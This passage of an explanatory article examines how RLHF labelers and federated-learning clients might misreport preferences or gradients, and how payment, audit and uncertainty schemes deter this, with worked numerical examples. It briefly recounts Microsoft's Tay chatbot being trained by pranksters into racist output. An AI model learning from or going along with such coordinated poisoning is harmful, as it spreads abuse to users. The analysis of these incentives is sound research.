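To lie successfully, labelers need to know something about one another. In the first example, labeler 1 had to know that B was A's main rival. If labeler 2 had valued the three replies at 0.3, 0.8 and 0.6, the same lie would have made C win and left labeler 1 with nothing. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) suggest that the incentive to lie may weaken when voters lack such information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but most labelers probably never learn how the developer uses their answers. Simple exaggeration takes less knowledge, since someone who wants a chatbot to favor one political party can always choose the reply that does.

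One person's labels also rarely have much effect. The full chatbot dataset contains over 200,000 comparisons by more than 3,000 people, so the average person contributed about 0.03% of it. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) cites work in which about 10% of evaluators had to act together to change a model substantially. Organized groups are therefore a more plausible threat than individuals, except where a developer relies on a small panel of experts.

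Many labelers are also contractors whose job is to apply the developer's guidelines, and they may never use the finished chatbot. They have more reason to work fast than to steer the model. Dai and Fleisig think that poor incentives, incomplete instructions and cognitive biases may be more common problems than strategic behavior.

Some labelers may not have stable preferences to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts. In the *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) experiments, annotators failed to notice that the researchers had swapped their stated preferences. People seem more consistent when the question is concrete. In the kidney data, they changed their answer on only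 6.9% of repeated questions.

No experiment or field study published through 2026 appears to test whether RLHF labelers misreport their preferences to steer a model. The closest evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed their choices when they knew they were training an AI. The participants may have wanted to teach it fairness, but the team did not ask about motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an account by the researchers' university, WashU.

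In a follow-up by the same team, *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could choose to read how their choices would train an AI for future players. Those who read this information rejected more unfair offers. Most people agreed to the training without reading about it, and they behaved like people who didn't know about it. If labelers are similar, most of the deliberate influence on a model may come from a small, informed minority.

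In a lab experiment described in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), participants changed their behavior when they believed doing so would get them better recommendations. But they were shaping their own recommendations, so they had no opponents to outvote and could see the effect of their changes.

The best-known case outside the lab is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Tay learned from its conversations, and within 24 hours pranksters had trained it to make racist comments. Fickinger and colleagues see this partly as users exaggerating their preferences to shift a shared model. The pranksters were arguably strategic as well as malicious, since they got the offensive chatbot they wanted.

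Tay's users could send extreme messages without facing any consequences themselves. Fickinger and colleagues show that people have more reason to be honest when they have to live with what they report. In their example, three people vote on three options, and each voter also gets some direct benefit from the option they vote for. If this benefit counts as much as the outcome of the vote, the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation falls from a third to a ninth. If it counts for enough, honesty is always best. A chatbot could give users a similar reason to be honest by asking them to choose between two replies and continuing the conversation from the one they chose.

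## Payments and penalties for reported updates

In the example with A, B and C, C gained 2.29 by exaggerating its gradients by 10%, while the other two lost 2.40. A payment can remove C's motive to exaggerate by making it bear the others' loss as well as its own.

### Charging for harm to others

The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, developed between 1961 and 1973, charges each agent for the harm its report does to everyone else. Suppose A, B and C again want the numbers 0, 2 and 10, and a unit of squared error costs each of them one euro. The server uses the mean of the reports as the model, which minimizes the total loss. It then charges each agent the difference between the other agents' loss under this model and the lowest loss they could have had without that agent.

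| Agent | Others' loss at the mean, 4 | Others' lowest loss without the agent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| B | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| C | 20 | 2 | 18 |

If C reports honestly, it bears 54 euros, made up of its own loss of 36 and a payment of 18. If it reports 28 instead, it gets exactly the model it wants but pays 162. An agent's loss plus its payment always equals the group's total loss minus an amount the agent cannot influence, so every agent wants the model that is best for the group, which makes VCG strategyproof.

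The payments in this example add up to 28 euros. The server cannot split that money equally among the agents, because an agent's refund may depend only on the other agents' reports. With two agents, the surplus contains the product of their ideals, so no two such refunds can add up to it. With three or more agents and the losses used here, the surplus is a sum of squared differences between pairs of agents, and the server can refund each term to an agent outside the pair. A and B would then receive 2.67 and 14.67 euros, and C would pay 17.33. Most losses do not allow the surplus to be divided this way, so VCG budgets generally do not balance.

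VCG also requires a lot of computation in federated learning, since an exact calculation involves, for each client, training an extra model without that client's data. Chen and Wang point out that the server also needs the agents' true gradients or loss functions. In an earlier scheme by Angeli and Manfredi, agents report the values of their losses so that the server can calculate payments, which gives them a second quantity to misreport.

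The rule would work for labelers too. In the example with three labelers, reply B had the highest total value until labeler 1 rated it at 0 and made reply A win. Under VCG, labeler 1 would pay 0.6, because the other two value reply A at 0.9 and reply B at 1.5. That would leave labeler 1 with 0.4, compared with 0.6 from rating honestly. But labelers would have to state their values in money, which can't be worked out from comparisons between replies. The rule would also give more weight to people who are willing to pay more, and a developer may not want that when the question is how a chatbot should discuss politics.

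Economists showed in 1979 that payments can balance if honesty has to be the best strategy only when the others are honest. The three rules for reported updates described below all provide only this weaker guarantee.

### Scoring reports against other reports

Peer prediction pays people according to how well their reports fit other people's. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed it in 2005 for online ratings, where nobody can check whether a customer liked a product.

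Suppose half of all restaurants are good and each visitor judges correctly 80% of the time. If one visitor judges a restaurant good, there is a 68% chance that another will too. If the first visitor judges it bad, the chance that another judges it good is 32%. A website can turn each rating into the matching forecast of another visitor's rating and charge the visitor the forecast's squared error. If the others are honest, a visitor who judges the restaurant good expects to pay 0.22 for saying so and 0.35 for calling it bad, so honesty is an equilibrium.

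However, if everyone always answers "good", each visitor pays only 0.10. This is also an equilibrium, and it costs visitors less than honesty, but their answers give the website no information.

Dorner and colleagues cite two studies of peer prediction with people, and the results are mixed. *Trick or Treat* (2014), by Gao and colleagues, found that human raters can settle on dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium exists. In a 2021 study by Karger and colleagues, peer prediction produced forecasts about as accurate as scoring against the truth did. Waggoner and Chen proved in 2014 that peer prediction elicits what participants know in common rather than the truth itself. This is a drawback in collaborative learning, where an agent may be valuable because its data contain something the others lack.

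### A charge on distance from the average

For competing firms, which can add noise to their reports and subtract it again for their own use, Dorner and colleagues adapt peer prediction as follows. Each of $N$ firms sends a report $m_i$, the server calculates the average $\bar m$, and firm $i$ pays

$$p_i = C\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2-\frac{C}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\lVert m_j-\bar m\rVert^2.$$

The first term charges the firm for its distance from the average. The second gives it an equal share of what each of the others paid, so the payments add up to zero.

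To find the right $C$, suppose one firm adds noise of variance $\alpha^2$ and the others trust the average.

1. The average contains $1/N$ of the noise, so each rival's squared error rises by $\alpha^2/N^2$. The firm's reward rises by the same amount.
2. The firm's distance from the average contains $(N-1)/N$ of the noise, which raises its charge by $C(N-1)^2\alpha^2/N^2$.
3. Each rival's distance from the average contains $1/N$ of the noise. The rivals pay more as a result, and the firm gets $C\alpha^2/N^2$ of this back.

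Lying therefore costs more than it gains if

$$C > \frac{1}{(N-1)^2-1}.$$

The threshold is 1/3 for three firms and 1/80 for ten. With two firms, any charge fails because both are always equally far from the average, so their payments cancel out.

In the earlier example with ten firms, a firm that added noise of variance 400 gained 4.0. At $C = 1/80$ it also pays 4.0, and at any higher $C$ it loses money. This threshold does not depend on $\lambda$, the weight a firm gives its own error, because the noise does not affect that error. Honest firms pay nothing on average, and with ten firms each does better by joining than by working alone if its $\lambda$ is above 0.12.

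Dorner and colleagues also apply the charge in every round of a longer training run. For strongly convex losses, they prove that a high enough $C$ makes the most profitable amount of noise arbitrarily small, though not necessarily zero. This result covers only noise whose size the firms choose in advance.

### A charge on large gradients

Clients with different data have a reason to multiply their gradients by a factor above one. In round $t$, Chakarov and colleagues charge client $i$

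$$p_{i,t} = C_t\left[\lVert m_{i,t}\rVert^2-\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}\lVert m_{j,t}\rVert^2\right],$$

so clients that send larger gradients than the others pay those that send smaller ones. These payments also add up to zero.

When the shared model of A, B and C is at 4, their honest gradients are 8, 4 and −12. A then receives $16C_t$, B receives $88C_t$, and C pays $104C_t$. If C triples the gradient it reports, it pays $1256C_t$. But C keeps paying every round even if it reports honestly, because clients who want different models still have large gradients after training settles.

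Chakarov and colleagues prove that if the other clients are honest, a client's most profitable report differs from its true gradient by at most about $\varepsilon$ in each round. The server chooses $\varepsilon$ and sets the charge based on it. The result also holds when clients vary their factors at random or in response to earlier rounds.

It does not allow factors below one, and this matters because the charge rewards small gradients. Suppose a client only wants to lower its own loss. In the last round, sending $a$ times its gradient $g$ lowers that loss by about $\gamma a\lVert g\rVert^2/N$, where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, and adds $C_t a^2\lVert g\rVert^2$ to its payment. The best factor is

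$$a = \frac{\gamma}{2NC_t}.$$

A charge of $\gamma/(2N)$ would make honest reporting the client's best choice. The theorem's charge in that round is $\sqrt2\,\gamma L/(N\varepsilon)$, where $L$ limits how strongly a client's reward depends on the model. This is $2\sqrt2\,L/\varepsilon$ times as high, so the client would do best by sending a gradient close to zero. A client that shrinks its gradient loses influence over the model, as it would without payments, but here it also pays less.

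The theorem's charges would also be hard to use because, when the learning rate is small, the formula for $C_t$ contains a factor that roughly doubles for every two rounds still to come. Over thousands of rounds, this factor becomes astronomically large. In their experiments, Chakarov and colleagues use a constant charge instead.

Their bound on what a nearly honest client pays shows how heterogeneity raises the cost. Let $\zeta^2$ limit how far the clients' squared gradient lengths differ from that of the average loss, and let $\rho^2$ limit the differences in how noisy their gradients are. One part of the bound is proportional to

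$$\frac{2\zeta^2+\rho^2}{N\varepsilon}.$$

(The printed theorem omits the division by $\varepsilon$, but the division follows from the formula for $C_t$.) If the server halves the dishonesty it tolerates, this part doubles. It shrinks as the number of clients grows, even if heterogeneity also grows slowly with that number.

### Payments between neighbors

The rule of Chen and Wang needs no server, because neighbors already exchange their copies of the model after every round. If agent $i$'s copy in round $t$ is $\theta_{i,t}$, two neighbors can both calculate

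$$\Delta_i = \lVert \theta_{i,t+1}-2\theta_{i,t}+\theta_{i,t-1}\rVert^2,$$

which measures how much agent $i$'s latest step differs from the one before. The neighbor with the larger $\Delta$ pays the other $C_t$ times the difference. An agent with a $\Delta$ of 9 whose two neighbors have 4 and 1 pays them $5C_t$ and $8C_t$.

Chen and Wang compare changes between steps to remove much of the ordinary movement of training, but this can also remove signs of manipulation. With exact gradients and a small constant step size, all the copies would eventually stop moving, even if one agent permanently tripled its gradients. Every $\Delta$ would then be zero, and that agent would get a model closer to its ideal without paying a penalty. In practice, agents compute gradients on random batches of data. Tripling a gradient also triples its random error, which keeps the agent's $\Delta$ high.

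Chen and Wang's main result is that an agent's total gain from lying stays finite however long training lasts. They let the step size shrink in proportion to $(t+1)^{-v}$ and the tolerated dishonesty in proportion to $\delta(t+1)^{-r}$. A lie in round $t$ can then gain at most something on the order of $\delta(t+1)^{-(v+r)}$. If $v+r$ is above 1, these gains have a finite sum, on the order of

$$\frac{\delta\,(v+r)}{v+r-1}.$$

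Chakarov and colleagues allow the same $\varepsilon$ in every round, so their limit on the total gain grows as training continues. With Chen and Wang's rule, the model also converges to the one with the lowest average loss if the losses are convex.

Honest agents may still pay a lot in total. Chen and Wang prove that honest agents' expected payments per round approach zero, but their bound on these payments falls only in proportion to $(t+1)^{-(v-r)}$. In one of their experiments, $v$ was 0.55 and $r$ was 0.51, so the bound falls by only 31% over ten thousand rounds.

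### Tests on neural networks

The proofs require convex losses, but all three teams simulated their rules on neural networks, whose losses are not convex. One task was to recognize handwritten characters from FeMNIST, which contains about 818,000 characters from 3,597 writers. The other tasks were to recognize the sentiment of Twitter posts and to predict the next character in Shakespeare's plays.

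| | Dorner and colleagues | Chakarov and colleagues | Chen and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | FeMNIST, Twitter | FeMNIST, Twitter, Shakespeare | FeMNIST, Shakespeare |
| Who deviates | A third of the clients | One client in three | Two of five agents in a circle |
| Type of lie | Noise | Amplification or noise | Amplification or noise |
| What the deviator wants | A worse shared model | Low loss on its own data | Low loss on its own data |

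Dorner and colleagues measured a deviator's reward as the shared model's loss on test data, minus the deviator's payments. Deviators therefore gained only from harming the model, which is a harsh test. Without noise, the models reached 86% accuracy on FeMNIST and 68% on Twitter. The strongest noise they report for FeMNIST raised the loss by 0.042, and a charge of $C = 0.00005$ was enough to make adding it unprofitable. At four times that charge, 90% of honest clients paid less than 0.006 in total over the training run.

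On the Twitter data, weaker noise raised the loss by 0.079, so deterring it took a higher charge. At the highest charge tested, one honest client in ten paid more than 0.034, which is 43% of that increase in loss. The charge also worked when the server aggregated gradients by their median and measured distance from the median.

In the experiments of Chakarov and colleagues, each client held a third of the data. Without payments, amplifying updates raised a client's utility on FeMNIST and Shakespeare but hardly helped on Twitter. Once the charge was high enough, the more the deviating client amplified, the lower its utility. The payment rule also worked with federated averaging and with the coordinate-wise median, which made amplification less effective even without payments.

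Chen and Wang found that, without a charge, agents gained both by amplifying their reported updates and by adding noise to them. The gain from noise is surprising, because their model rewards agents only for low loss on their own data. A high enough charge made honesty the best choice. When dishonest agents chose the most profitable lie under a preset charge, the models were more accurate than without payments.

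None of the three teams reports what happens when clients shrink their gradients. The experiments also used simulated deviators, so they cannot show whether real firms would respond to the charges.

### Penalties without money

Firms may not want to pay their competitors, or may be unable to put a price on accuracy. Dorner and colleagues therefore propose a version in which the server gives suspicious firms worse information. Firm $i$ receives the average plus random noise with variance $C\lVert m_i-\bar m\rVert^2$. For honesty to be an equilibrium, $C$ must be above

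$$\frac{1}{\lambda_i(N-1)^2-1},$$

which is 1/161 for ten firms with $\lambda = 2$. The weight $\lambda$ matters here because firms now pay in accuracy.

Earlier versions of the paper had a gap here, which Dorner and colleagues found when they used a language model to try to formalize their results in Lean, a language for writing proofs that computers can check. A firm that uses only its own data is unaffected by noise in the server's answer. It can therefore add unlimited noise to its report and ruin the average for everyone else, while its own error rises only to what it would be if it worked alone.

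The corrected theorem assumes that no firm gives its own data too much weight. The upper limit on that weight is

$$1-\frac{1}{\sqrt{C\lambda_i(N-1)^2(1+C)}}.$$

A higher $C$ relaxes the assumption, but honest firms then receive more noise too. For ten firms with $\lambda = 2$, each with a squared error of 1 when it works alone and 0.1 under honest pooling, the trade-off looks like this:

| $C$ | Upper limit on the weight of a firm's own data | Error of an honest firm |
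|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.55 |

Dorner and colleagues suggest that firms might respect such a limit anyway if they are determined to improve their own estimates at least a little. Monetary payments do not need this assumption, because a firm that ignores the average still has to pay.

A server can also ration access to the model. In *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (Pagoti, Sinha and Sural, 2025), clients add noise to protect their privacy, and they earn more tokens when they report adding less noise. They need tokens to buy the updated model. Tokens expire after a few rounds, and clients must train on a recent model, so they have to keep earning. The server doesn't need to know how much clients value privacy or accuracy.

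The scheme relies on clients to report truthfully how much noise they add. Pagoti and colleagues argue that clients would not understate their noise, because no money is at stake and the model would get worse. But tokens buy something the clients want, and the analysis assumes that one client's choice of noise does not noticeably change the model's value. Under that assumption, a client could add a lot of noise, claim to have added little, and collect the tokens without losing anything.

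### Unusual data, collusion and enforcement

Payments based on other agents' reports can penalize honest agents for being different. Suppose nine of ten firms have a mean of 0 and the tenth has a true mean of 5. Under the charge on distance, the tenth firm pays $20C$, the same as if its true mean were 0 and it had falsely reported 5. Dorner and colleagues assume that firms draw their data from a common distribution and can't predict whether they will be outliers. A hospital with unusual patients can predict this and may decide not to take part, even though its data would improve the model most. Dorner and colleagues recommend keeping $C$ as low as possible and charging only firms, not individuals.

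A low $C$ is less effective against collusion. Dorner and colleagues expect their rule to withstand small coalitions, but the charge that deters a single liar is not enough to deter a coalition. Suppose several of the ten firms add the same secret number $b$ to their reports. They can subtract its effect from the average they get back, while the other firms trust the distorted average.

| Colluding firms | Gain for each from rivals' errors | Payment by each | $C$ needed to deter them |
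|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.010\,b^2$ | $0.80\,Cb^2$ | 0.0125 |
| 2 | $0.036\,b^2$ | $0.53\,Cb^2$ | 0.067 |
| 3 | $0.070\,b^2$ | $0.31\,Cb^2$ | 0.225 |
| 4 | $0.107\,b^2$ | $0.13\,Cb^2$ | 0.8 |
| 5 | $0.139\,b^2$ | 0 | No charge works |

Deterring two colluding firms takes more than five times the charge that deters one. If five of the ten firms collude, their updates are as far from the average as the honest firms' updates, so nobody pays. If six collude, the four honest firms pay them.

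Dorner and colleagues acknowledge that their game also has dishonest equilibria, but argue that firms would find these hard to coordinate on because honesty is the obvious choice and gives a higher total reward. However, the raters studied by Gao and colleagues settled on dishonest strategies even though an honest equilibrium was available, which is a reason for caution.

The server must also know roughly how much a rival's error is worth to the firms. The threshold of 1/80 applies when a unit of a rival's squared error is worth one unit of money to a firm. If it is worth a million, $C$ must be a million times as high. The firms know these values better than the server does, and a firm that plans to lie has an incentive to understate them. For neural networks no formula gives a reliable $C$, and the experiments on FeMNIST and Twitter needed quite different values. Lying remains profitable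 if the charge is too low, but setting it too high makes honest clients pay more for bad luck. Chen and Wang likewise note that stronger guarantees of honesty mean higher payments, which could drive some agents away.

Finally, someone has to calculate and collect the payments. If secure aggregation hides individual updates, the server needs an additional protocol to measure their size or their distance from the average. Dorner and colleagues' rule can work without a server if the firms publish their reports and can credibly commit to paying. In Chen and Wang's scheme, neighboring agents can check how much each owes, but this doesn't force anyone to pay. Deposits, like those in Su and colleagues' audits, would solve this if someone trustworthy held them. Procaccia and colleagues' reimbursements avoid debts between agents but require outside money.

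Chen and Wang concede that a malicious agent trying to disrupt training could keep sending tiny gradients while collecting payments from the others.

### Monitoring and sanctions

A platform can also inspect some clients and punish those it catches. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) models a client's payoff as $V-\alpha D$, where $V$ is what the client gets from its behavior, $D$ is how often audits flag it, and $\alpha$ is the size of the sanction. A harmful strategy $g$ stops being better than an honest one $h$ when

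$$\alpha \ge \frac{V(g)-V(h)}{D(g)-D(h)}.$$

Suppose cheating on a public benchmark earns a client 10 more than honesty, and audits flag 30% of cheating clients and 5% of honest ones. The sanction must then be at least 40 to offset this gain. If audits flag both groups equally often, no sanction is high enough.

Sanctions can also discourage useful cooperation. Some clients might share information that improves everyone's model and gain 4 each, but trigger audit flags 12% of the time because their updates look alike. They would stop cooperating once the sanction exceeded about 57, so a sanction between 40 and 57 would deter cheating and preserve the cooperation.

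The paper states that the sanction needed to deter cheating is never higher than the one that ends all useful cooperation, but its assumptions don't guarantee this. If audits in the example flag only 15% of cheats, deterrence requires a sanction of 100, and a much smaller sanction already ends the cooperation. The platform would then need better audits rather than larger sanctions. The paper suggests combining public benchmarks with secret tests and concentrating audits on the clients with the most room to cheat. Its method for allocating a limited audit budget achieves at least 63% of the best possible result.

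### Deterrence through uncertainty

A planner may be able to deter lies without payments or audits if agents do not know which lie would help them. Zhang, Parasnis and Amin (2026), in *Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents*, study a planner who sets prices or subsidies for a network of agents, such as firms that benefit from one another's research. The planner asks one agent at a time about its preferences and adjusts the prices. An agent might gain by overstating or understating its preferences, depending on its place in the network.

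Before asking for a report, the planner gives the agent several descriptions of its network surroundings and says that only one is genuine. Suppose that under the first description, overstating gains 2 and understating loses 2, while under the second, overstating loses 3 and understating gains 3. An agent that judges each option by its worst case will tell the truth, because honesty never loses anything. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an agent's report is nearly honest, with an error that shrinks as the planner's price adjustments get smaller.

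Other agents still lie. An optimist picks the lie with the best possible outcome, and an agent that considers the first description 70% likely expects to gain 0.5 by overstating. Even a cautious agent may lie if the planner accepts very large exaggerations and the decoys are too weak. Zhang and colleagues resort to VCG-like payments for agents that maximize their expected payoff, and use audits for malicious agents.

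They suggest that the approach could extend to federated learning in which a server sets a reward for clients who may misrepresent their data. It seems less suited to ordinary gradient averaging, because clients can see the current model. If the model is at 4 and client C wants it at 10, C has little doubt about which way to lie, even if it knows nothing about A and B.
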